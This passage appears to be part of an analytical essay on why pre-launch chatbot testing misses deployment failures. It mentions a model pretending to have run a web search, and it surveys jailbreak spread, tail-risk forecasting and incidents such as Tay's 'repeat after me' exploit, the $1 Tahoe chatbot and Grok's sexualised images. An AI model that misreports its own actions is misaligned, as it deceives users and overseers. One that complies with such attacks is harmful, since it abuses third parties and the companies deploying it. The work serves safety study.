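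Copied methods are much less reliable than that. *PrompTrend* (2025) gives success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from the chat platform Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit, and 1.3% for those from GitHub. At 2.8%, the 9,000 copies would produce about 250 successes, which is still 25 times the original estimate. Sharing a finished exploit greatly increases the number of successes after the first, though it does not make the first come sooner.

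Sharing also helps developers, who can read the same websites and block the jailbreaks they find. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreaks that usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. People on Discord had asked others not to post these prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only public websites would have learned of these jailbreaks months late.

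### Forecasting what a larger crowd would find

A test team that cannot make a billion attempts may still be able to estimate what they would find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), which came mostly from Anthropic, presents a method for doing this. The method estimates the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether the model refused. Even if the model refuses every request in the test, these probabilities show how close it came to giving a harmful answer.

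The chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of one request. This is the earlier formula without the assumption that all attempts are equally likely to succeed. Much of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be in a larger set of requests.

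First, it converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. For each of them it estimates S, the fraction of all requests that would score higher, and it fits a straight line through the ten points:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. To forecast the score that only one request in n exceeds, the researchers set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). They expect a straight line because, for one common family of distributions, log S becomes nearly straight at the highest scores. This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

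As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team tests 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds, so the next exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8. The forecast success rate is therefore about 1 in 460 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The team would expect a fairly usable exploit among 100,000 requests, even though the best one it found in testing worked only about once in 10,000 tries.

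Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual safeguards wrote the requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was within that range 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

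A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to distinguish a model that is close to failing from one that is not. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In that experiment, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its tries.

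The method's main limitation is that it forecasts only the effect of more requests. The simulated attackers did not adapt, and the test requests came from the same source as those in the larger set. The larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many requests as its testers sent. Because the line depends on ten requests, an unusual sample can skew it.

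In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Beginning a reply with an offensive word is much milder than giving weapons instructions, but forecasts of both could be too low for the same reason. They describe a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred copies. If the model's behaviour on common prompts doesn't indicate how it handles this one, no way of extrapolating from them will help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to protect a password,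 this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in that model, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where the rate changed substantially.

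Replaying old conversations predicts ordinary misbehaviour better than it predicts deliberate attacks. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%, the same as the test team's chance of finding the exploit in the first example. The old conversations do include some attacks, but the attackers were targeting an older model. A hostile user refused by the new model would write a different second message, and the simulation ends before that message.

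## Why does a safe record with one group of users fail to predict another?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted only 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016, although the company had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, put XiaoIce's users at some 40 million in a blog post that Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes. That is far more people than any test team could supply, and enough that even rare exploits should have turned up, including most of the weaknesses that the two chatbots shared.

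XiaoIce's record mainly showed that it could keep people talking. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) describes a companion meant to satisfy people's need for communication and affection. Its designers tuned it to maximise the number of turns per conversation, which averaged 23. That average is poor evidence of safety, because a user who spent an hour trying to provoke the chatbot would have raised the average too.

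*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce's technology. Both chatbots searched a store of recorded conversations and ranked possible replies. Tay's persona was an American woman aged 18 to 24 who used slang, told jokes and commented on people's selfies. Lee later wrote that Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay to make talking with it a "positive experience". Tests with that aim are suited to users who want a pleasant conversation.

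Microsoft expected some trouble, and one of Tay's rules dealt with Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tay still swore at Zoë Quinn, one of the campaign's main targets, within hours of launching.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay went live on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe, on the morning of 23 March. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from public posts. At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on a board of the website 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they teased the chatbot more or less at random, and got some laughs but found no dependable exploit. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay had a "repeat after me" function that would post whatever text a user dictated. Five minutes later, instructions for using it appeared on 4chan.

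Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets by the time Microsoft took it offline, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack, but he admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* reports that Tay came back a week later, after Microsoft "inadvertently activated" the account during testing, as the company told reporters. Tay sent hundreds of users the same message, telling them they were too fast and should rest. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, adds that it seemed to be stuck in a loop, talking to itself. This looks like an ordinary malfunction, and Microsoft soon switched Tay off again.

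### What Tay learned and what it only echoed

The evidence that Twitter taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist is weaker than the popular story suggests. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and reported, in an article in the AI Incident Database, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated, though some of the odder ones were unprompted. Exploring Possibility Space first said that the dictated text had entered Tay's memory and shaped its later replies, but withdrew the claim the same day after finding no sign that Tay had reused the text.

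IEEE Spectrum says that Tay also absorbed some of what the attackers taught it. As an example, it cites an innocent question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, to which Tay replied by linking him to Hitler and totalitarianism. But a program that assembles sentences from a large body of internet text could produce that reply without having learned it from 4chan users. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which explanation is right without Tay's code or logs.

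If Tay picked up its abuse from users on the day, testers could not have found that abuse beforehand, although they could have tested how easily Tay learned. But one tester could have exposed a function that repeats text by giving it a rude sentence before the launch. This kind of abuse wasn't new either. A reader of Exploring Possibility Space recalled abusing chatbots with similar commands in the chatrooms of the late 1990s, and the blog's author then found a "repeat after me" command in ALICE, an older chatbot.

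Attackers also misused a feature that had worked well in China. XiaoIce could comment on photographs, and its users sent it pictures of their dogs and their meals. On Twitter, people used the same ability to get Tay to make offensive remarks about Hitler. Microsoft could not have learned about this kind of misuse from the pictures XiaoIce's users had sent for years.

### Four explanations for the difference

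The different outcomes in China and on Twitter could be due to the users, the platform, Chinese moderation and law, or the design of the chatbots. These explanations are hard to separate because Microsoft changed the language, country, personality and probably some of the code all at once when it launched Tay.

Neff and Nagy play down the role of design, writing that the same code which worked well in China became "a racist sociopath" when American internet users got hold of it. But they studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, not the program itself. It is unclear whether XiaoIce had Tay's command for repeating text. If it didn't, that difference alone could explain much of the worst abuse. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, gives the design explanation some support. Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, left the chat if the user persisted, and stayed online from 2016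 to 2019.

Twitter gave Tay's attackers an audience, since anyone could see a shocking reply and share it. Neff and Nagy acknowledge that the Chinese networks were less public, but they doubt that the platforms alone explain the difference. Tay's record on Kik and GroupMe, where it talked with people in private, would be a useful comparison. But news coverage concentrated on Twitter, and abuse in a private chat becomes public only if somebody shares a screenshot.

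The legal explanation comes from Ars Technica journalist Peter Bright, whom Santa Clara University quotes. He suggested that Chinese censorship, and the restraint users learn from it, may have protected XiaoIce. He argued that nobody could teach it about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the censors would delete the messages.

Microsoft also restricted XiaoIce itself. In November 2016 the company confirmed that it filtered "a range of topics" (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). XiaoIce answered one message about toppling the Communist Party with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." That reply makes sense only if some users were trying to catch the chatbot out, so XiaoIce apparently had hostile users too, and a defence against them. Microsoft may have added the filter after Tay's failure, though, so it is uncertain how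 much filtering contributed to XiaoIce's good record before then.

### XiaoIce on QQ

Events in 2017 partly tested these explanations. That March, QQ, a messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, introduced two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing (ABC, *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China*, 2017). XiaoBing was XiaoIce under another name (The Register, *Off-messenger*, 2017). By then XiaoIce had 100 million users in China, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017).

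Within five months Tencent had removed both chatbots. BabyQ had told users that it did not love the Communist Party. When asked about its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, XiaoBing had answered that it dreamed of moving to the United States. Users shared the conversations online. Liu writes in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it is unclear whether Tencent acted on its own initiative or on government orders.

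Chinese law, moderation and Microsoft's filters were therefore not enough to keep XiaoIce out of trouble. People could copy its private replies and post them elsewhere, so the trouble did not require a public feed like Twitter's. The people who asked about the China dream may have been hostile or merely curious. Either way, they only had to raise a subject on which one wrong sentence could cause a scandal.

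The removals also show that XiaoIce's good record depended on who was judging it. Tencent could not ignore a joke about emigrating, though the same joke would not have harmed an American company's reputation. When a developer takes a chatbot to a new country, different answers are forbidden, and the old record contains little evidence about them.

Still, a few embarrassing replies over several months are much less serious than a flood of abuse in one afternoon. XiaoIce did not collapse in China as Tay did on Twitter, so its users' restraint and the filters may well have helped. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men* reports that Tencent's other messaging app, WeChat, later removed XiaoIce too, and that the chatbot's developers responded with what their chief executive called "an enormous filter system". He said the filter made the chatbot "dumber", and many of its devoted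 users felt betrayed.

### Was learning the problem?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, instead blame "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. They argue that testing works for ordinary software because the code is fixed at release and somebody understands it well enough to trace an error. A learning program keeps changing after release, so its developers cannot be confident about what it will do. In their view, such software always has weaknesses like those Tay's attackers exploited, and Microsoft should have expected something to go wrong even if it could not predict what.

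This is a good argument about software that learns, but it may not fit Tay well. If users dictated most of the worst tweets, a program that learned nothing would have posted them too.

Their practical advice is sounder. They wanted people at Microsoft to check Tay's replies during the first day, so that the public would never see the offensive ones and the attackers would not know whether they had succeeded. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so if a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, 17 people working at once could have kept up, though Tay would have answered more slowly.

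Miller and colleagues also recommend testing such software on consenting volunteers in a controlled environment. This would protect the public from a harmful program, and it is how a university would run an experiment on people. But people who sign up for a company's study are unlikely to resemble the ones who gathered on 4chan, so a chatbot could pass months of such tests and still fail on its first day in public.

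### Lee Luda's filters

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, knew about Tay and still ran into much the same problem. It launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company had built the chatbot from some 10 billion messages exchanged on the messaging app KakaoTalk. Estimates of Lee Luda's users range from about 400,000 (DW, *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*, 2021) to more than 750,000 (The Korea Times, 2021).

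Some male users drew the chatbot into sexual conversations and shared tips for making it a "sex slave". Others got it to insult minorities. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch.

Scatter Lab had tested Lee Luda with users beforehand. According to the company's statement in Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, it added a filter for each discriminatory or hateful expression the testers found. The filter was partly a list of what went wrong in the testers' conversations, so it could not block an insult that nobody had provoked during the trial. Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive, conceded on 8 January that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation. According to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy Again*, he mentioned Tay and promised to teach the chatbot which language was bad, with the first results due within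 three months. The company suspended the service on 11 January.

Lee Luda suggests that Twitter alone does not explain Tay's failure, since Lee Luda's conversations took place in private messages and its attackers found their audience on other websites. But hostile users do not explain all of Lee Luda's failures. It responded with disgust to a question about lesbians, and said something similar about subway seats reserved for pregnant women. An ordinary user could easily have asked about either. The testers probably talked about other things, so the tests missed these topics for reasons that had little to do with the testers' goodwill.

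### From vetted companies to anonymous players

A developer can also lose track of its users when it sells access to its model to another company. OpenAI turned GPT-3, one of its early language models, into a commercial service in 2020 and promised to vet customers carefully. One customer was Latitude, a start-up that made AI Dungeon, a game in which players typed their character's actions and the model wrote what happened next. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against sexual content and hate speech but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

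In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players of Latitude's game were getting it to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. It had checked Latitude, which had a reputation and a contract to lose, but the game's more than 20,000 daily players had not gone through a similar check.

The earlier record did contain warnings. AI Dungeon had started in December 2019 with an older OpenAI model, and within its first months players reported that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes without being asked. Latitude had also banned players it caught producing such material. OpenAI could have learned a good deal from these past users, because they were much the same people as the later ones. But the useful evidence was on the game's forums, where vetting businesses would not have found it.

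Latitude's first remedy then failed with the innocent players. On 26 April it tested a filter without telling them, Utah Business reports, and some complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting it off. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude blamed a very short deadline and said it had not adopted OpenAI's filters because they blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. A filter that causes little trouble in an office program can ruin a game, so false alarms are as hard to predict as misses from one product to another.

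GPT-3 did not change as people played, so Miller and colleagues' explanation does not apply here. Changes in the users and the product were enough to make the earlier safe record a poor predictor.

A newer model's failure rate can depend heavily on the product, even when the requests stay the same. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about eleven times as many harmful answers without the system prompt from the company's chat site. A business that builds on the model with different instructions could see far more failures than Anthropic's site does, though separate safeguard classifiers may catch some of them. Language matters too, as the comparison of models in US English and Mexican Spanish showed.

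### When a record carries over

A test record supports predictions only about users like those in the test. More attempts by the same kind of people will not change this.

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously bad answer in one of every 100,000 conversations with ordinary users, and in one of every 50 with hostile users. If h is the share of conversations that are hostile, the overall failure rate is

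h × 1/50 + (1 − h) × 1/100,000

The table gives the expected number of failures in 10,000 conversations.

| Share of hostile conversations | Expected failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 20.1 |

A developer that tests only with ordinary users will probably see no failures in 10,000 conversations. If 1% of the public's conversations are hostile, the overall failure rate is 21 times the rate among ordinary users. Extending the test to a million ordinary conversations would produce about ten failures and a good estimate of the ordinary rate, but it would still not measure the rate among hostile users. The rule of three has the same limit. Applied to XiaoIce's 40 million users, it would have given a tiny upper bound on the risk, but only for people who used XiaoIce as those users did.

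The formula also suggests that an old record can help if the test included enough hostile users and the developer recorded their results separately. The developer can then recalculate the overall rate for a launch that will attract more of them. XiaoIce's logs probably contained thousands of attempts to embarrass it. Records of those attempts would have been more useful to Tay's developers than XiaoIce's average conversation length, although Chinese taboos would still have been a poor guide to American ones.

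The calculation assumes that hostile users succeed at a steady rate, but Tay's attackers had little success for six hours, then found the repeat function and told many others about it.

### Who agrees to be a tester?

Most ways of recruiting test users filter out hostile people. People generally volunteer to try a chatbot because they like the idea of it. Employees want their company's product to succeed, and business customers have contracts to protect. A company that offers early access by invitation will choose people it trusts. Microsoft's trial of an early version of Bing's chatbot in India did reach members of the public, but a trial in one country has the same limits as XiaoIce's record.

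A diverse group of testers may still include no hostile users. Lee wrote that Microsoft had studied Tay with "diverse user groups", which might mean people of many ages, backgrounds and tastes. Such a group will find jokes that fall flat and questions the chatbot misunderstands, but it may not include anyone who wants to make the chatbot praise Hitler.

People also behave better in a company's trial, because they have usually given their names and know that somebody may read the conversation. Someone who would use an anonymous account to coax a chatbot posing as a student into sexual talk might not do so in a trial. Even a random sample of the public could therefore behave more politely in the trial than after the launch.

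Developers hire red teams partly to supply the hostility missing from trials with friendly users. If Microsoft had asked a red team to make Tay say something vile, the team would probably have found the chatbot's repeat function in an afternoon. But red-teamers usually work towards goals the developer sets, and they stop when the contract ends. The people on 4chan chose their own goal and kept at it for six hours because they enjoyed it.

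## What do hostile users want?

The 4chan users who attacked Tay could not have sold anything they got out of it. Most hostile users researchers have interviewed since then also had motives other than money. They were curious, enjoyed the challenge, or wanted an answer that a chatbot had refused to give them. Criminals attack chatbots too, but interviews underrepresent them because they seldom agree to take part.

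### Curiosity, play and protest

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks online and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews averaged nearly an hour, and the researchers asked people to demonstrate an attack on screen.

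Most interviewees attacked models in their own time because they found it interesting or fun. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" trying to see whether a model would do something. They also invented games, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead, and one interviewee challenged friends and family to play.

Some interviewees enjoyed having an audience. One tweeted ChatGPT's rewrite of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. Another, who used to do improvised comedy, said that publishing the results and talking with people who responded was part of the play. A few attacked AI systems for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do so.

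Others were closer to protesters, including one who wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his models under control. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a different kind of protest, in which social media users try to expose suspected propaganda accounts by giving them instructions that only a chatbot would follow. One widely shared screenshot shows an account with a Russian flag following such an instruction, though the paper labels the image unverified.

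None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm, but the study was unlikely to find anyone who did, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their jailbreaks openly and defined red-teaming as non-malicious. They also chose not to count how many people held each motive.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed ordinary users in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They questioned 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in the summer of 2024. About 28% had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. Roughly half of this group gave each of three reasons: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and getting specific information. Many gave more than one. The questionnaire did not offer attention or money as an answer, so the survey can't show how common those motives are.

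Some of these people were hardly attackers. One respondent said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request, and Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description than jailbreaking. But if just one in a hundred of the 28% tried seriously, that would be almost three in every thousand regular users, compared with the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example of 10,000 attackers.

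Few hostile users need advanced methods. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Members of these communities help each other. In the data behind *PrompTrend*, 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, where users can improve on one another's attempts in real time.

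Some hostile users also want to show off. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts built from users' conversations with a social chatbot, which they had posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot, while others were trying to "tame" it or start a sexual conversation. Since they chose to post these exchanges, many presumably wanted others to see what they had achieved.

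### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny, the jailbreaker who broke GPT-OSS, combines several of these motives. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m. the same day.

In an interview with VentureBeat, he said he had started about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. (The article dates his Discord community to May 2023, so he may have started earlier than he remembered.) He said he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over the other side's researchers and resources. He also hoped to convince people that content filters were largely futile, and he thought removing them would make a future conflict with sentient AI less likely.

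By then Pliny was doing some paid red-teaming, but money does not seem to be his main aim. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it also announced a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Pliny posted his jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately, which Gülen thought had probably hurt his chances of a prize. According to the description of Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), he had also turned down a challenge from Anthropic and was leading BT6, a group of 28 hackers. In 2026 he claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5.

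### A car for a dollar

An embarrassing answer can be an easy way to get attention. Many chatbots are free to use, and a screenshot costs nothing. A well-known company's name attracts the audience, since few people would share a rude poem by a chatbot they had never heard of. Launch week is an especially good time to try, because journalists and users are already looking for news about the system and nobody has made the obvious jokes yet. But a single popular post can attract a crowd long after launch.

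In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. The site had a chatbot from Fullpath, which had been selling ChatGPT-based chatbots to dealers for about six months. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that White wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked it to write a computer program. It did, and his screenshots got thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon.

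Hours later someone copied the screenshots to X, and other people came to try the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a list price of at least $58,195, according to VentureBeat. The deal was not legally binding. Fullpath shut down the dealer's chatbot.

Fullpath's chief executive defended the chatbot in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023). He counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and wrote that 99% had failed. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. "Real shoppers don't do this stuff," Horwitz added, which is probably true. But if his figures are right, about 30 attempts succeeded, and one was enough for the story. At a minute per attempt, the visitors would have spent 50 hours seeking answers that were useful to them only as jokes.

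In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, asked its chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot couldn't find the parcel, put him through to a person or give him a phone number. In an interview quoted by Barrhead News, he said he "was getting so frustrated" that he tried to find out what the chatbot could do. It wrote a poem about how useless DPD was, and after a few more messages it swore.

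BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about the incident got 800,000 views in 24 hours. Other X users joined in to mock the company (Fortune, 2024). DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years, blamed an update from the day before, and switched the AI off. Those years of successful use came before the update, so they were weak evidence about the updated system. Any customer service chatbot will also frustrate some of its users, and a hired tester would not have shared Beauchamp's frustration.

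### Google and the edible rocks

Google's AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model and shown with search results, attracted the same kind of attention. Google made them available to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of summaries that included advice to eat rocks or use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google attributed advice like the glue suggestion to jokes on discussion forums.

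Google's *AI Overviews* says the company had red-teamed the feature, checked it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a proportion of search traffic. It attributes some of the errors to new searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". Google says practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. But Google could only guess at the motives of the people searching, and it had an interest in blaming them. Someone who asked how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, for example, could have wanted a real answer.

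Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake. Forging a screenshot is even easier than finding a real error, and the people who forged them evidently cared more about having something to share than about testing the system.

A spokesperson had earlier called the examples "extremely rare queries". Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* objected that 15% of Google's queries are new, so rare queries make up a large share of the total. Rarity also offers little protection when people ask a question because it gets a bad answer. Google later reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview led to a content policy violation. That rate counts harmful or obscene material, so it may leave out answers that were only ridiculous.

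Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries. In April 2025, Willison invented a saying about a swan and a hurricane, asked Google what it meant, and still got an earnest explanation.

### Grok and the sexualised images

The Chevrolet, DPD and Google jokes targeted companies. In late December 2025, users of X began using Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform, against other people. They flooded its account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis or sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that it had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the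 period as nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, reached a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. Extrapolating from this sample gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

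With such a large sample, chance could hardly have changed that total much. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear, some of whom may have agreed to the picture. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children, but that figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction.

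xAI's early response did little to discourage the users. Musk himself had at first reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) reported on 2 January that the company had been silent for days, and that a widely quoted apology was text Grok had generated at a user's request. When the news agency AFP asked about CCDH's findings, xAI's automated reply was "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs.

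Most of these requests may not have been exploits, because xAI might not have meant to block them. Fortune (2026) describes users simply asking for a woman in a transparent bikini, and notes that Musk promoted Grok as edgier than its rivals. Finding this weakness took no skill, so a tester who typed the same request would probably have found it too.

The image counts do not show why people made the requests. Sexual interest presumably explains many of them, and the public replies also let users humiliate someone in front of an audience. Users had more reason to repeat these requests than the one in the Chevrolet case, because each new photograph could give them a new victim, while a second offer of a Tahoe for a dollar would have been less funny than the first.

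### Attackers who enjoy trying

Developers plan their tests around a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they want and what an attack would cost them. A criminal who weighs cost against gain will attack only if pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the output to him and c is the cost of trying. He has little reason to jailbreak a chatbot for petrol bomb instructions, because they are easy to find elsewhere, so V is close to zero. A developer can deter such a criminal by lowering p or raising c.

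People who attack for fun, by contrast, enjoy the attempt, so c may be negative, and V depends on how many people will share the answer. A stronger safeguard lowers p but can raise V, because beating it is more impressive. Pliny told VentureBeat that being told he can't do something makes him "obsessively persistent". The visitors to the Chevrolet site kept trying for hours, although nearly all their attempts failed.

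A threat model that includes only criminals will therefore underestimate how many people attack and how long they persist. It will also give the red team the wrong goals. Anthropic's automated attacker pursues goals such as encrypting a victim's files, which make sense for a criminal but would not have led it to ask a car dealer's chatbot for a poem. To test for pranksters, a developer could ask its red team for the screenshot most likely to spread and let the testers choose the subject. It should then examine each success individually, because a 1% success rate can still produce a scandal. For search, testers would need to look for questions that only jokers have answered, because a sample of typical queries will contain few such questions.

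### Is embarrassment harmless?

Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees thought that testers already spent too much of their limited time on offensive answers. One asked who cares if a private chatbot is rude to the person who provoked it. Someone who has spent twenty messages goading a chatbot is unlikely to be shocked when it insults them. The Chevrolet case partly supports this view. Horwitz says that every attempt to hack the chatbot failed, and he told Business Insider that it never revealed confidential data. Fullpath even offered new customers a free trial "in honor of the viral traffic". Testing also can't prevent all embarrassment, because people can forge screenshots.

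These are good reasons to test for help with nerve agents before testing for swearing. But they apply mainly when only the person who asked sees the answer. The interviewee who dismissed private rudeness also said that rudeness becomes a problem when it affects other people. He mentioned social media bots that users had tricked into insulting others, and a children's story website that showed pictures of beheaded people after it was attacked. Grok's images also harmed people who had never spoken to the chatbot.

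Pranksters can also help people with worse intentions. Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks has more than 10,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. A criminal can copy a jailbreak from the collection even if he would never have bothered to find one himself.

A company whose chatbot talks privately to one customer at a time, and has no access to money or other people's data, can reasonably deal with embarrassing answers last. xAI could not do this because Grok altered photographs of strangers and posted the results publicly.

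## Do developers fail to foresee hostile use, or do they accept it?

A developer whose tests leave out pranksters may never have thought of them, or may have decided to accept their jokes in order to launch early. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, because either way the developer releases a system and users soon break it. The two cases need different remedies, because better forecasts would help a developer that did not foresee the attacks but would change little for one that did.

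### Optimism bias and the inside view

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely for oneself or one's own project than they are. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, the students rated their chances of good events as above average and of bad events as below average. They were especially optimistic about bad events they thought they could control, or for which they could picture a typical victim. Developers could easily be too optimistic for both reasons, since they control their own product and may think of Tay as the typical chatbot that goes wrong.

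Weinstein then had students list the factors that affected their own chances of experiencing eight events. A second group read these lists and became less optimistic, apparently because the lists reminded them that other people had advantages too, though they were still too optimistic. A company that thinks its red team makes it safer than its rivals might likewise become less sure after reading how much testing those rivals did.

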